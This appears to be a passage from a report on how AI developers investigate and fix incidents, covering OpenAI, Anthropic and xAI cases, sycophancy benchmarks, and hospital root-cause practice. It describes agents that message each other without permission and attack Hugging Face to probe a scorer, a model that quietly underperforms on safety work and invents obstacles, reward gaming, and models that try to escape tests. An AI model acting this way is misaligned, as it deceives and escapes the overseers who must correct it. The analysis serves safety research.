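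OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices examining its incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

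The investigators also revised their account of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the early account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a security test. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to work out the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little about the main motive.

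OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also published on 26 August, names four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Evidence for the second pattern includes the agents' message board, where 93% of the tasks discussed were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898).

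OpenAI also describes an earlier repair that failed. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal server that supplied software packages. Engineers blocked a known route to administrator access and rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased an earlier message board. Tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant this was. The repair fixed the security fault they had diagnosed, but the agents still had a reason to cooperate and found another way to do it.

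METR's report is a much stronger check on what the agents did than on why training led them to do it. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the two organisations agreed to exclude the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned remediation. For example, OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. One of its researchers suggested a similar explanation to the investigators, but they could not pursue it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

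Even within their remit, the investigators depended on what OpenAI supplied. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators say they significantly revised their report as a result. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

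The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents too. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026, so Anthropic's revised diagnosis still rests mainly on Anthropic's own work.

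METR published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, but neither was an investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single company document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI is speeding up the company's research. They do show how much the terms of a review can vary:

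| Review | Evidence available | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI's incident | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the basic scope and terms |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of that report | Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part, and removed nothing |
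| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Confidential evidence from inside the company | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The terms are a limitation, but a company's right to remove material matters less if readers know when the company has used it. METR could disclose whether removed evidence was important to its conclusions, and it did so in the review of Anthropic's research. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their concern that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions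 about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic changed its risk assessment before it published the new diagnosis. In the *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### When nobody finds the exact cause

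On 4 November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so, for instance by abandoning solutions that worked or inventing obstacles. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was for improving AI capabilities, and about 10% when told it was for safety. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

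OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it narrowed the possibilities. The matched tasks show that the description itself made a difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so something at that stage probably widened it. The drop was also associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would give many people doubts. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. On that view, part of the fault lies in the model concealing its reluctance rather than in the reluctance itself.

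This suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. OpenAI could tell the model that it may decline a task as long as it says it is declining, and reward it for doing so. Researchers could then use the matched tasks to check whether the hidden gap shrinks. To find out whether the doubts drive the behaviour, they could compare safety tasks that raise ethical questions with equally difficult ones that don't. They could also run the matched tasks on copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to see when the gap widened and what the model was learning at the time.

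In the meantime, OpenAI can limit the damage by giving sensitive work to a model without the gap, or by having people or another model repeat a sample of it. Adding more of the existing monitoring would be a poor substitute, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This particularly matters to investigators because they now use models to read transcripts, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If they used GPT-6 Astra to find out why a model had misbehaved, it might treat the job as safety research and do it badly without saying so.

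These measures would treat or contain the problem in one model. OpenAI would still not know which part of training to change, so it would have to test the next model for the same gap.

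## Checking whether the failure came back

Before new evidence arrives, a postmortem should state what would count as the same failure, because developers gain from a narrow definition and their critics from a broad one.

### What counts as coming back

| What returns | Example with a flattering chatbot | What it suggests about the first repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same behaviour by the same route | Engineers again give too much weight to users' approval, and the model flatters people | Somebody undid the repair or never completed it |
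| The same behaviour by a new route | A new memory feature makes the model flatter people | The diagnosis may have been right, but other contributing factors remained |
| Only the same broad category of failure | A different reward signal teaches the model a different bad habit | Little about the diagnosis, though the developer's tests of reward signals may still be weak |

Critics of single-cause explanations predict that the failure will return through a different cause. If it returns through the same cause, that is more embarrassing for the developer, but it supports the diagnosis because it suggests that the named cause does produce the failure. Fitting both failures into one broad category proves little by itself, since almost any chatbot defect could go under "training had an unexpected effect".

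If a repair only reduces a failure, later complaints may be about what remained rather than a recurrence. Telling the two apart requires running the same test on the model from before the failure, the faulty model and the repaired one. Complaint counts are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many people use the product and whether journalists are interested.

A period without a recurrence can also be luck. If each update had a one in five chance of bringing the flattery back, five updates in a row would still avoid it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and that chance would fall below 5% only after 14 updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, and at that pace 14 updates would take almost three years.

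### The version OpenAI went back to

In its two posts on the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", whose behaviour it called more balanced. It did not name that version, and other sources disagree about which it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, released in late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

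The March version is much more likely. OpenAI had updated the model in March, which fits its word "previous", and the reporters had interviewed dozens of employees. The November label has the format OpenAI uses for versions it offers to outside programmers, which may have caused the confusion.

Which account is right matters because going back to November would also have undone whatever changed in March, whereas going back to GG, which was already sycophantic, did not undo it. In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received the first warnings, puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't date every case, so we can't tell how many involved GG after the rollback.

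Besides rolling back the April update, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests. The product was therefore not exactly the one from March, and the new prompt may have made GG flatter people less than it had then. OpenAI published no scores comparing GG with the April update, but according to the newspaper, the rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. Complaints from May to August 2025 are therefore better evidence that the fault persisted than that it recurred.

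### GPT-5 and the return of warmth

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. This time OpenAI had changed the training, grading the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and using the grades as a reward signal. In April, OpenAI's launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy.

The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better. Its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

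The fixed-message scores are the weaker evidence. If the test grader resembled the training grader, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the two differed. The A/B result is stronger because it comes from real conversations, but OpenAI gave only relative reductions, so a reader can't tell whether the rate fell from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

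Outsiders also found improvement, though they mostly tested how the model treated vulnerable people, which overlaps only partly with flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, in which GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that GPT-5 was much better in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI updated the model again on 3 October, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

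Many users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold. About a week after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

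Both could be right. A test for undeserved agreement may not count a stock compliment, and one irritated programmer can't establish how common the compliments were. An automatic "Great question!" is flattery in the ordinary sense, but it does far less harm than praising a ruinous business plan. OpenAI didn't publish its definition, so we can't tell whether this was a mild recurrence.

In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky". Users' liking for warm replies, which had contributed to the April failure partly through a reward signal, was influencing the product again, this time through managers responding to complaints. A postmortem that blames only the reward signal gives nobody a reason to watch the managers' decisions.

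### What the measurements from 2026 can show

Users still disagreed in September 2026, when TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while others thought recent versions were less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o. The main studies of newer models show that sycophancy persists, but they did not include the April 2025 model, so they can't show how much has changed since then.

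In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who sends five messages and presses for agreement or praise. Another model judged whether the chatbot yielded or flattered without good grounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of 390 scenarios. Failure rates among the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were deliberately hard. *FIGS* created two versions of each and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models tested.

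Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, so a single-message test would have missed nearly all of them. Length mattered even more in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a user who has a false belief and never concedes. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25% of the questions within 5 turns and on 65% within 25, including 2% where it didn't know the right answer to begin with. A developer could truthfully report either figure. In models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning often still contained the correct answer when the model gave in. Few real users argue for 25 turns, but those who do may include the people most attached to a false belief.

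A fix can also lower the score for the original failure while introducing a new one. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%. On a separate set of scenarios, failures to acknowledge the user's feelings properly rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. GPT-5's users had complained of a similar coldness. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth brought sycophancy down to 8.2% without the extra coldness, although the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own test.

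Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million real conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer that published only the overall rate would hide the areas where sycophancy is most likely to recur.

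Anthropic noted that people push back more in conversations about relationships (21% of them, against an average of 15% elsewhere), and that Claude is more sycophantic when they do (18%, against 9% without pushback). These figures explain very little of the difference. If the 18% and 9% applied everywhere, the expected rates would be:

- relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%
- other subjects: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% ≈ 10.4%

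More frequent pushback would raise the rate for relationship conversations by about half a point, but the observed rate is 16 points above the overall average. Pushback may raise the rate more in these conversations than in others, or the one-sided stories people tell about their partners, which Anthropic also mentions, may be the larger factor.

Anthropic built training scenarios from these patterns, and its next model, Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. To check this, researchers gave the new model real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and asked it to continue them. This is close to an ideal test for recurrence because it replays known failures, but it probably makes the new model look somewhat better than it is. A chatbot's replies vary, so an old model would also do better on a second attempt at conversations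 chosen because it had failed them. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop, since many other things changed between the two models.

Benchmarks usually test models through the API, the connection programmers use, so their scores also may not describe what people see in the ChatGPT app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers to the same 1,000 prompts through the API and the public chat interface.

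None of these sources reports anything as extreme as the flattery of April 2025. OpenAI most likely ended that episode and later reduced the underlying tendency without removing it. If so, the rollback worked as an emergency repair, and the later changes to training did more to protect against a repeat.

### The goblins

OpenAI's goblin problem is an unusually clear case of a fault that returned, because a word is easier to count than flattery. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the problem to November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Investigators looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause then.

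The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time it was concentrated in one personality. Users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. But a third of the mentions came from responses without Nerdy, which limited what removing it could achieve.

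OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

1. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal favoured the playful style that Nerdy called for.
2. Some of the rewarded responses mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem.
3. The model began to use these words more often. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the Nerdy prompt was absent, although the reward applied only when it was present.
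4. OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model trained on those examples became still more inclined to mention goblins.

Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with Nerdy, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the root cause, and a search of its fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Someone who checked only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the personality was the cause and that removing it had fixed the problem.

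Here the original cause had left copies of its effects in the training data, whereas with a joint cause, the remaining factors produce the failure only if the missing one returns. Removing the original cause is therefore not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each new model inherits 60% of its predecessor's goblin rate through reused examples, and the reward then triples it. The rate grows by 80% with each model (0.6 × 3 = 1.8). Without the reward, it shrinks by 40% each time, so after two models it is still at 36% of its starting level. If engineers also filter the examples so that only 10% carries over, it falls to 1% over the same two models.

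OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins when running in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

The evidence for the loop is good but incomplete. OpenAI tracked the words during training, which is better than inferring the cause from complaints. However, it doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 on filtered examples, so we don't know how much the reused data contributed. It also doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5's own training still included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the goblins came back partly by the original route because the repair came too late. If not, reused data is the best explanation, and they came back by a new route. A model trained entirely after the repair would test the repair better than GPT-5.5 did.

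That test should count other words as well as "goblin". OpenAI's search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics of the model, while most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. If the test counted only "goblin", a model could pass while overusing one of the other words.

The personalities are connected to the flattery of April 2025. In its first post on that episode, OpenAI promised that users would be able to choose from multiple default personalities. GPT-5 arrived with four, which Fortune (2025) lists as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) presented them as a way to reduce excessive agreeableness. Training for one of these personalities then rewarded the model for mentioning goblins.

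This sequence of events does not prove that the response to flattery caused the goblins. OpenAI might have built the personalities anyway, because it also thought no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Goblins are not flattery, so they are a recurrence of the April failure only under a very broad heading such as "reward signals with unforeseen effects". But a developer that tested its remedies only for sycophancy would have missed them.

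### Grok's instructions

Grok's failures in 2025 are harder to classify because its behaviour differed each time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the incidents up to 8 July, and Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement on two more faults a week later.

| Date in 2025 | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help | Reversed the change |
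| May | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt | Published the prompts and promised that no employee could change them without review |
| 8 July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code change had brought back old instructions | Removed the old code and restructured the system |
| By 15 July | Called itself "MechaHitler" when asked its surname, and looked up Musk's opinions when asked for its own | It had found a viral meme online, and had reasoned that it should agree with its maker | Edited the prompts |

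In May Grok also expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised modification too.

xAI's account of 8 July is the most detailed. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the faulty code was live for 16 hours. Engineers ran ablations on the instructions it had restored, and these identified three as the main culprits. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and stay engaging. xAI concluded that they had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

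In the same statement, which Wccftech quotes, xAI called the code change the root cause and described it as "independent of the underlying language model". The description is accurate because the change altered Grok's instructions, not the model, but the model may still have contributed to the failure. None of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, so the hateful content had to come from posts on X, the model's training, or both. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that posts on X had been part of that training.

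xAI's ablations could not have ruled out the model, because they varied the instructions and kept the model fixed. To test its role, engineers would have to give the same instructions and the same posts to a different model. If that model declined to praise Hitler, Grok's training was a contributing factor. The word "deprecated", which xAI used for the old instructions, is another clue. It implies that Grok had once run on them. If it did so without such posts, they were not enough to cause the failure, and something else must have changed. By OpenAI's account, a similar instruction in ChatGPT's prompt had not caused the flattery of April 2025.

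Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This describes the model's behavior, so it fits poorly with an explanation limited to code. A week later, after Grok 4 kept searching for Musk's opinions, xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025). No instruction had told Grok 4 to follow Musk's views, so editing the prompt could only counteract a tendency that the prompt had not caused.

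The surname fault also resembles the goblin loop. Grok's posts of 8 July had made "MechaHitler" a meme, and Grok 4 found the meme when it searched the web for its surname. Even if the first repair stopped Grok from producing such posts, a later model could still read about them online.

The first three incidents in the table look like one recurring failure if we group them by how they happened instead of by what Grok did. Each time, a change to the instructions Grok received reached the public before anyone caught its effect. In February and May, someone edited the prompt directly. In July, the change came through code that pulled in old text, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss. The behaviours themselves were hiding criticism of Musk, bringing up South Africa and praising Hitler, which have little in common, although the Holocaust remark in May and the posts in July were both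 antisemitic. The mid-July faults are separate because they arose from the way Grok 4 reasoned and searched.

That makes it hard to accept xAI's description of the July episode, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, as an isolated incident. It was isolated only if we count just failures caused by that particular code change. Outsiders could test the broader reading by finding out what happened to the safeguards that xAI promised in May. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked which checks the company had put in place and whether testing before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. If the July change passed those checks, xAI needed better ones. The May repair was incomplete if the checks did not exist or did not cover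 code.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok in its public prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. This instruction may have contributed to the posts, but it is not among the three that xAI blamed. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found a version of it in Grok 4's prompt after the July repair, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated. Keeping the instruction was defensible if xAI's ablations had tested it and found that it didn't contribute, but if they had tested only the restored instructions, nobody had checked whether it helped to produce the posts.

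## Choosing fixes and deciding when an incident is closed

Hospitals have far more experience than AI developers with fixes that don't last. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious events. Researchers have read hundreds of the resulting reports to see which fixes the investigators chose.

### Strong and weak fixes in medicine

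The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) is guidance on how hospitals should investigate. Its title, read as "RCA squared", stands for "root cause analysis and action". One of its two leaders was James Bagian, the former astronaut who called root cause "a bad term", and the guidance complains that the usual name implies a single cause. It ranks fixes in an *action hierarchy*, mainly by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

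- **Stronger** actions change the equipment, the building or the process. One example is tubing that physically fits only the correct connector.
- **Intermediate** actions include checklists, software alerts and extra staff.
- **Weaker** actions include training, warnings and new policies.

The ranking classes having two nurses calculate a dose independently as an intermediate action, but having one nurse review another's calculation as a weaker one, presumably because the reviewer has already seen an answer. Every investigation should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Weaker actions are often necessary and can serve as temporary measures, but according to the guidance, they are unlikely to be enough alone.

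Investigators mostly choose weaker fixes. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, read 302 analyses that a 750-bed American teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. The hospital's investigators proposed a total of 499 fixes in 106 of these analyses. (The abstract gives 731, but the percentages fit 499.) Training made up 20.0% of the fixes, changes to a process 19.6% and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. After staff left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at meetings.

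The hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients and nine of procedures at the wrong site. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events kept recurring because the fixes were weak. That is plausible, but they did not trace particular fixes to later events. Nearly two-thirds of the analyses proposed no fix at all, so some repeats may have followed inaction rather than weak fixes. The hospital also performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 objects in eight years is roughly one per 11,000 operations. With that many operations, the hospital could have improved a good deal and still had repeats.

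*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. It rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and found no strong recommendation in 72% of the analyses. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) found similar proportions in 300 investigations from three Australian states in 2022 and 2023. It rated 51% of recommendations medium and 43% weak, which leaves about 6% strong.

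Independent investigators can also recommend weak fixes. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) classed 36 of 39 recommendations by England's national patient safety investigators as weak and none as strong. The investigators could not compel anyone to act, and some said they had softened recommendations that the recipients called unachievable. An outside reviewer of an AI company could face the same pressure to soften recommendations.

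*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The surgeon had brought one lens into the room, and an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon chose the wrong lens for another patient. The investigators had identified the presence of a second lens as a cause, but none of the actions the article lists would have kept a second lens out of the room.

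Peerally and colleagues identify eight problems with root cause analysis, including its name. They also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of planned actions, and warn that a fix can create a new risk somewhere else, which they call "risk migration". The hospital can then use the report to say it has done something.

### Do strong fixes work better?

Grading recommendations as weak doesn't show that they failed. Better evidence for the hierarchy comes from psychiatric wards run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose patient safety centre devised the hierarchy in 2001. From late 2007, staff used a checklist to find and remove physical hazards, such as points from which a patient could hang a noose. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) reports that suicides on the wards fell from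 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions and stayed low for seven years.

A checklist alone would count as an intermediate action, but this one led staff to make physical changes, which are stronger. The study has no comparison group, though, and in its yearly figures the rate had already fallen from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The researchers also worked at the centre that devised the hierarchy.

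Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, argue that ranking fixes by strength doesn't account for how well a fix suits its hazard. If staff make mistakes because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. Liberati and colleagues studied 42 fixes in British hospitals, and 35 were weak by a similar ranking, but they doubt that this shows which ones would fail.

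Data on recurrence would settle the argument, but there is little of it. None of the 11 articles reviewed in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* gave comprehensive figures. In one, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, but managers are not neutral judges of their own fixes. The hierarchy is most useful as a prompt to look for a stronger fix before settling for a reminder.

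### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers can use the hierarchy's main test, whether a fix depends on people's memory, if they also check whether it depends on the model's compliance. A system prompt telling a chatbot not to flatter works only if the model follows it, much as a poster on a hospital wall works only if staff remember it. Disconnecting a test environment from the internet depends less on memory or compliance, like using tubing that fits only one connector.

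Anthropic tried two kinds of fix after it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 and users complained. It first added startup notices and made the effort setting more visible, to show users they could raise it themselves. Most kept the lower default. Anthropic then raised the default, so the fix no longer depended on users noticing the notices or the setting.

Retraining a model also looks like a strong fix because it doesn't rely on people remembering to do something, but its effects are much less predictable than those of replacing a connector. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests made it refuse too much. In another case, penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide the behaviour. Developers therefore can't assume that the most fundamental fix is the safest.

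However, developers can usually measure how well a fix works, while hospitals have to guess. An engineer can give a chatbot the same thousand prompts with and without a fix in an afternoon, whereas the VA study had only 29 suicides to count over about 15 years. A ranking of fixes is a substitute for such evidence, so a developer with good test results should rely on those instead.

### What each AI fix closes and leaves open

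The common fixes in AI postmortems act at different points between a model's training and the harm:

| Fix | What it closes | What stays open | New fault it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a line of the prompt | A bad instruction | Tendencies from training; products with other prompts | Coldness, or worse answers to unrelated questions |
| Roll back the update | Every route that needs something in the update | Faults in the older version; the process that approved the update | The return of problems the update had solved |
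| Remove a reward signal | That signal's influence on future training | Other signals with the same bias; habits the model already has | Loss of whatever the signal taught usefully |
| Filter the training data | Learning from the examples removed | Examples the filter misses; rewards for the same behaviour | Gaps in what the model knows |
| Add an evaluation | The unnoticed release of a model that fails it | Failures it doesn't cover; a launch despite a bad score | Training that improves the score but not the behaviour |
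| Release gradually | Harm to everyone at once | The fault itself; harm that develops slowly | Confusing complaints, because users have different versions |
| Monitor use | Harm that continues unnoticed | Whatever the monitor misses or people dismiss | False alarms; a model that learns to evade the monitor |
| Change decision rights | A release that nobody had the authority to stop | Faults that nobody notices | Delay, or approval as a formality |

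A prompt change can fully fix a problem that the prompt caused. Using one to counteract training is riskier, because each added instruction may affect other behaviour. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For security tests, it asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. Such a claim turned out to be false in the summer of 2026, and an instruction would still apply if somebody left a connection open.

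Developers can roll back training as well as a released product. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Engineers went back to a version that predated these habits and changed the training tasks. Without that change, the resumed training could have taught the model the same habits again.

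Removing a reward or a set of examples has the opposite weakness, since it affects future training but doesn't undo what a model has learned. The goblins persisted in GPT-5.5 partly for a similar reason. Repairs to training data also depend on people. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and reinstated those only after repair. Some flawed environments still stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, which is a less drastic change to decision rights than letting testers block a launch.

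A new evaluation should at least catch the failure that prompted it. After a bug made Claude Code forgetful, Anthropic checked this by running its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to improve the reviewer, but a test on one known bug can't show how many unknown bugs it would find.

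Monitoring is stronger when it can stop the actions it detects. After the 2026 security incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that recognizes when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company used a modified version during training to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor.

When engineers know several routes to a failure, they should look for a factor that the routes share. In the Shakespeare example, both routes to an outage needed heavy traffic, so a way to shed excess load would block both, while fixing the leak would block only one. Sometimes no single fix is enough, and then the number of fixes matters less than whether they cover every known route. The invented chatbot whose flattery returned with a new feature had three routes to failure, and no one change was part of all three. Its developer would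 need at least two fixes. Removing the feedback and memory changes would block all three routes, but removing the memory and fresh-data changes would leave one open.

### The case for a fast, narrow fix

None of this justifies delaying an obvious repair while people are being harmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations a day. Changing the prompt tonight would prevent 60% of these, while a full repair would prevent all of them but take 15 days.

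- Waiting for the full repair allows 150,000 harmful conversations.
- Changing the prompt first allows 4,000 a day, or 60,000 over the same 15 days.

The main danger of the quick fix is that engineers will think the failure is resolved and move on to other work. But in this example, the quick fix would do more harm than good only if it delayed the full repair by more than 22 days (90,000 ÷ 4,000 = 22.5). A developer can guard against such a delay by setting a deadline for the full repair on the night it changes the prompt.

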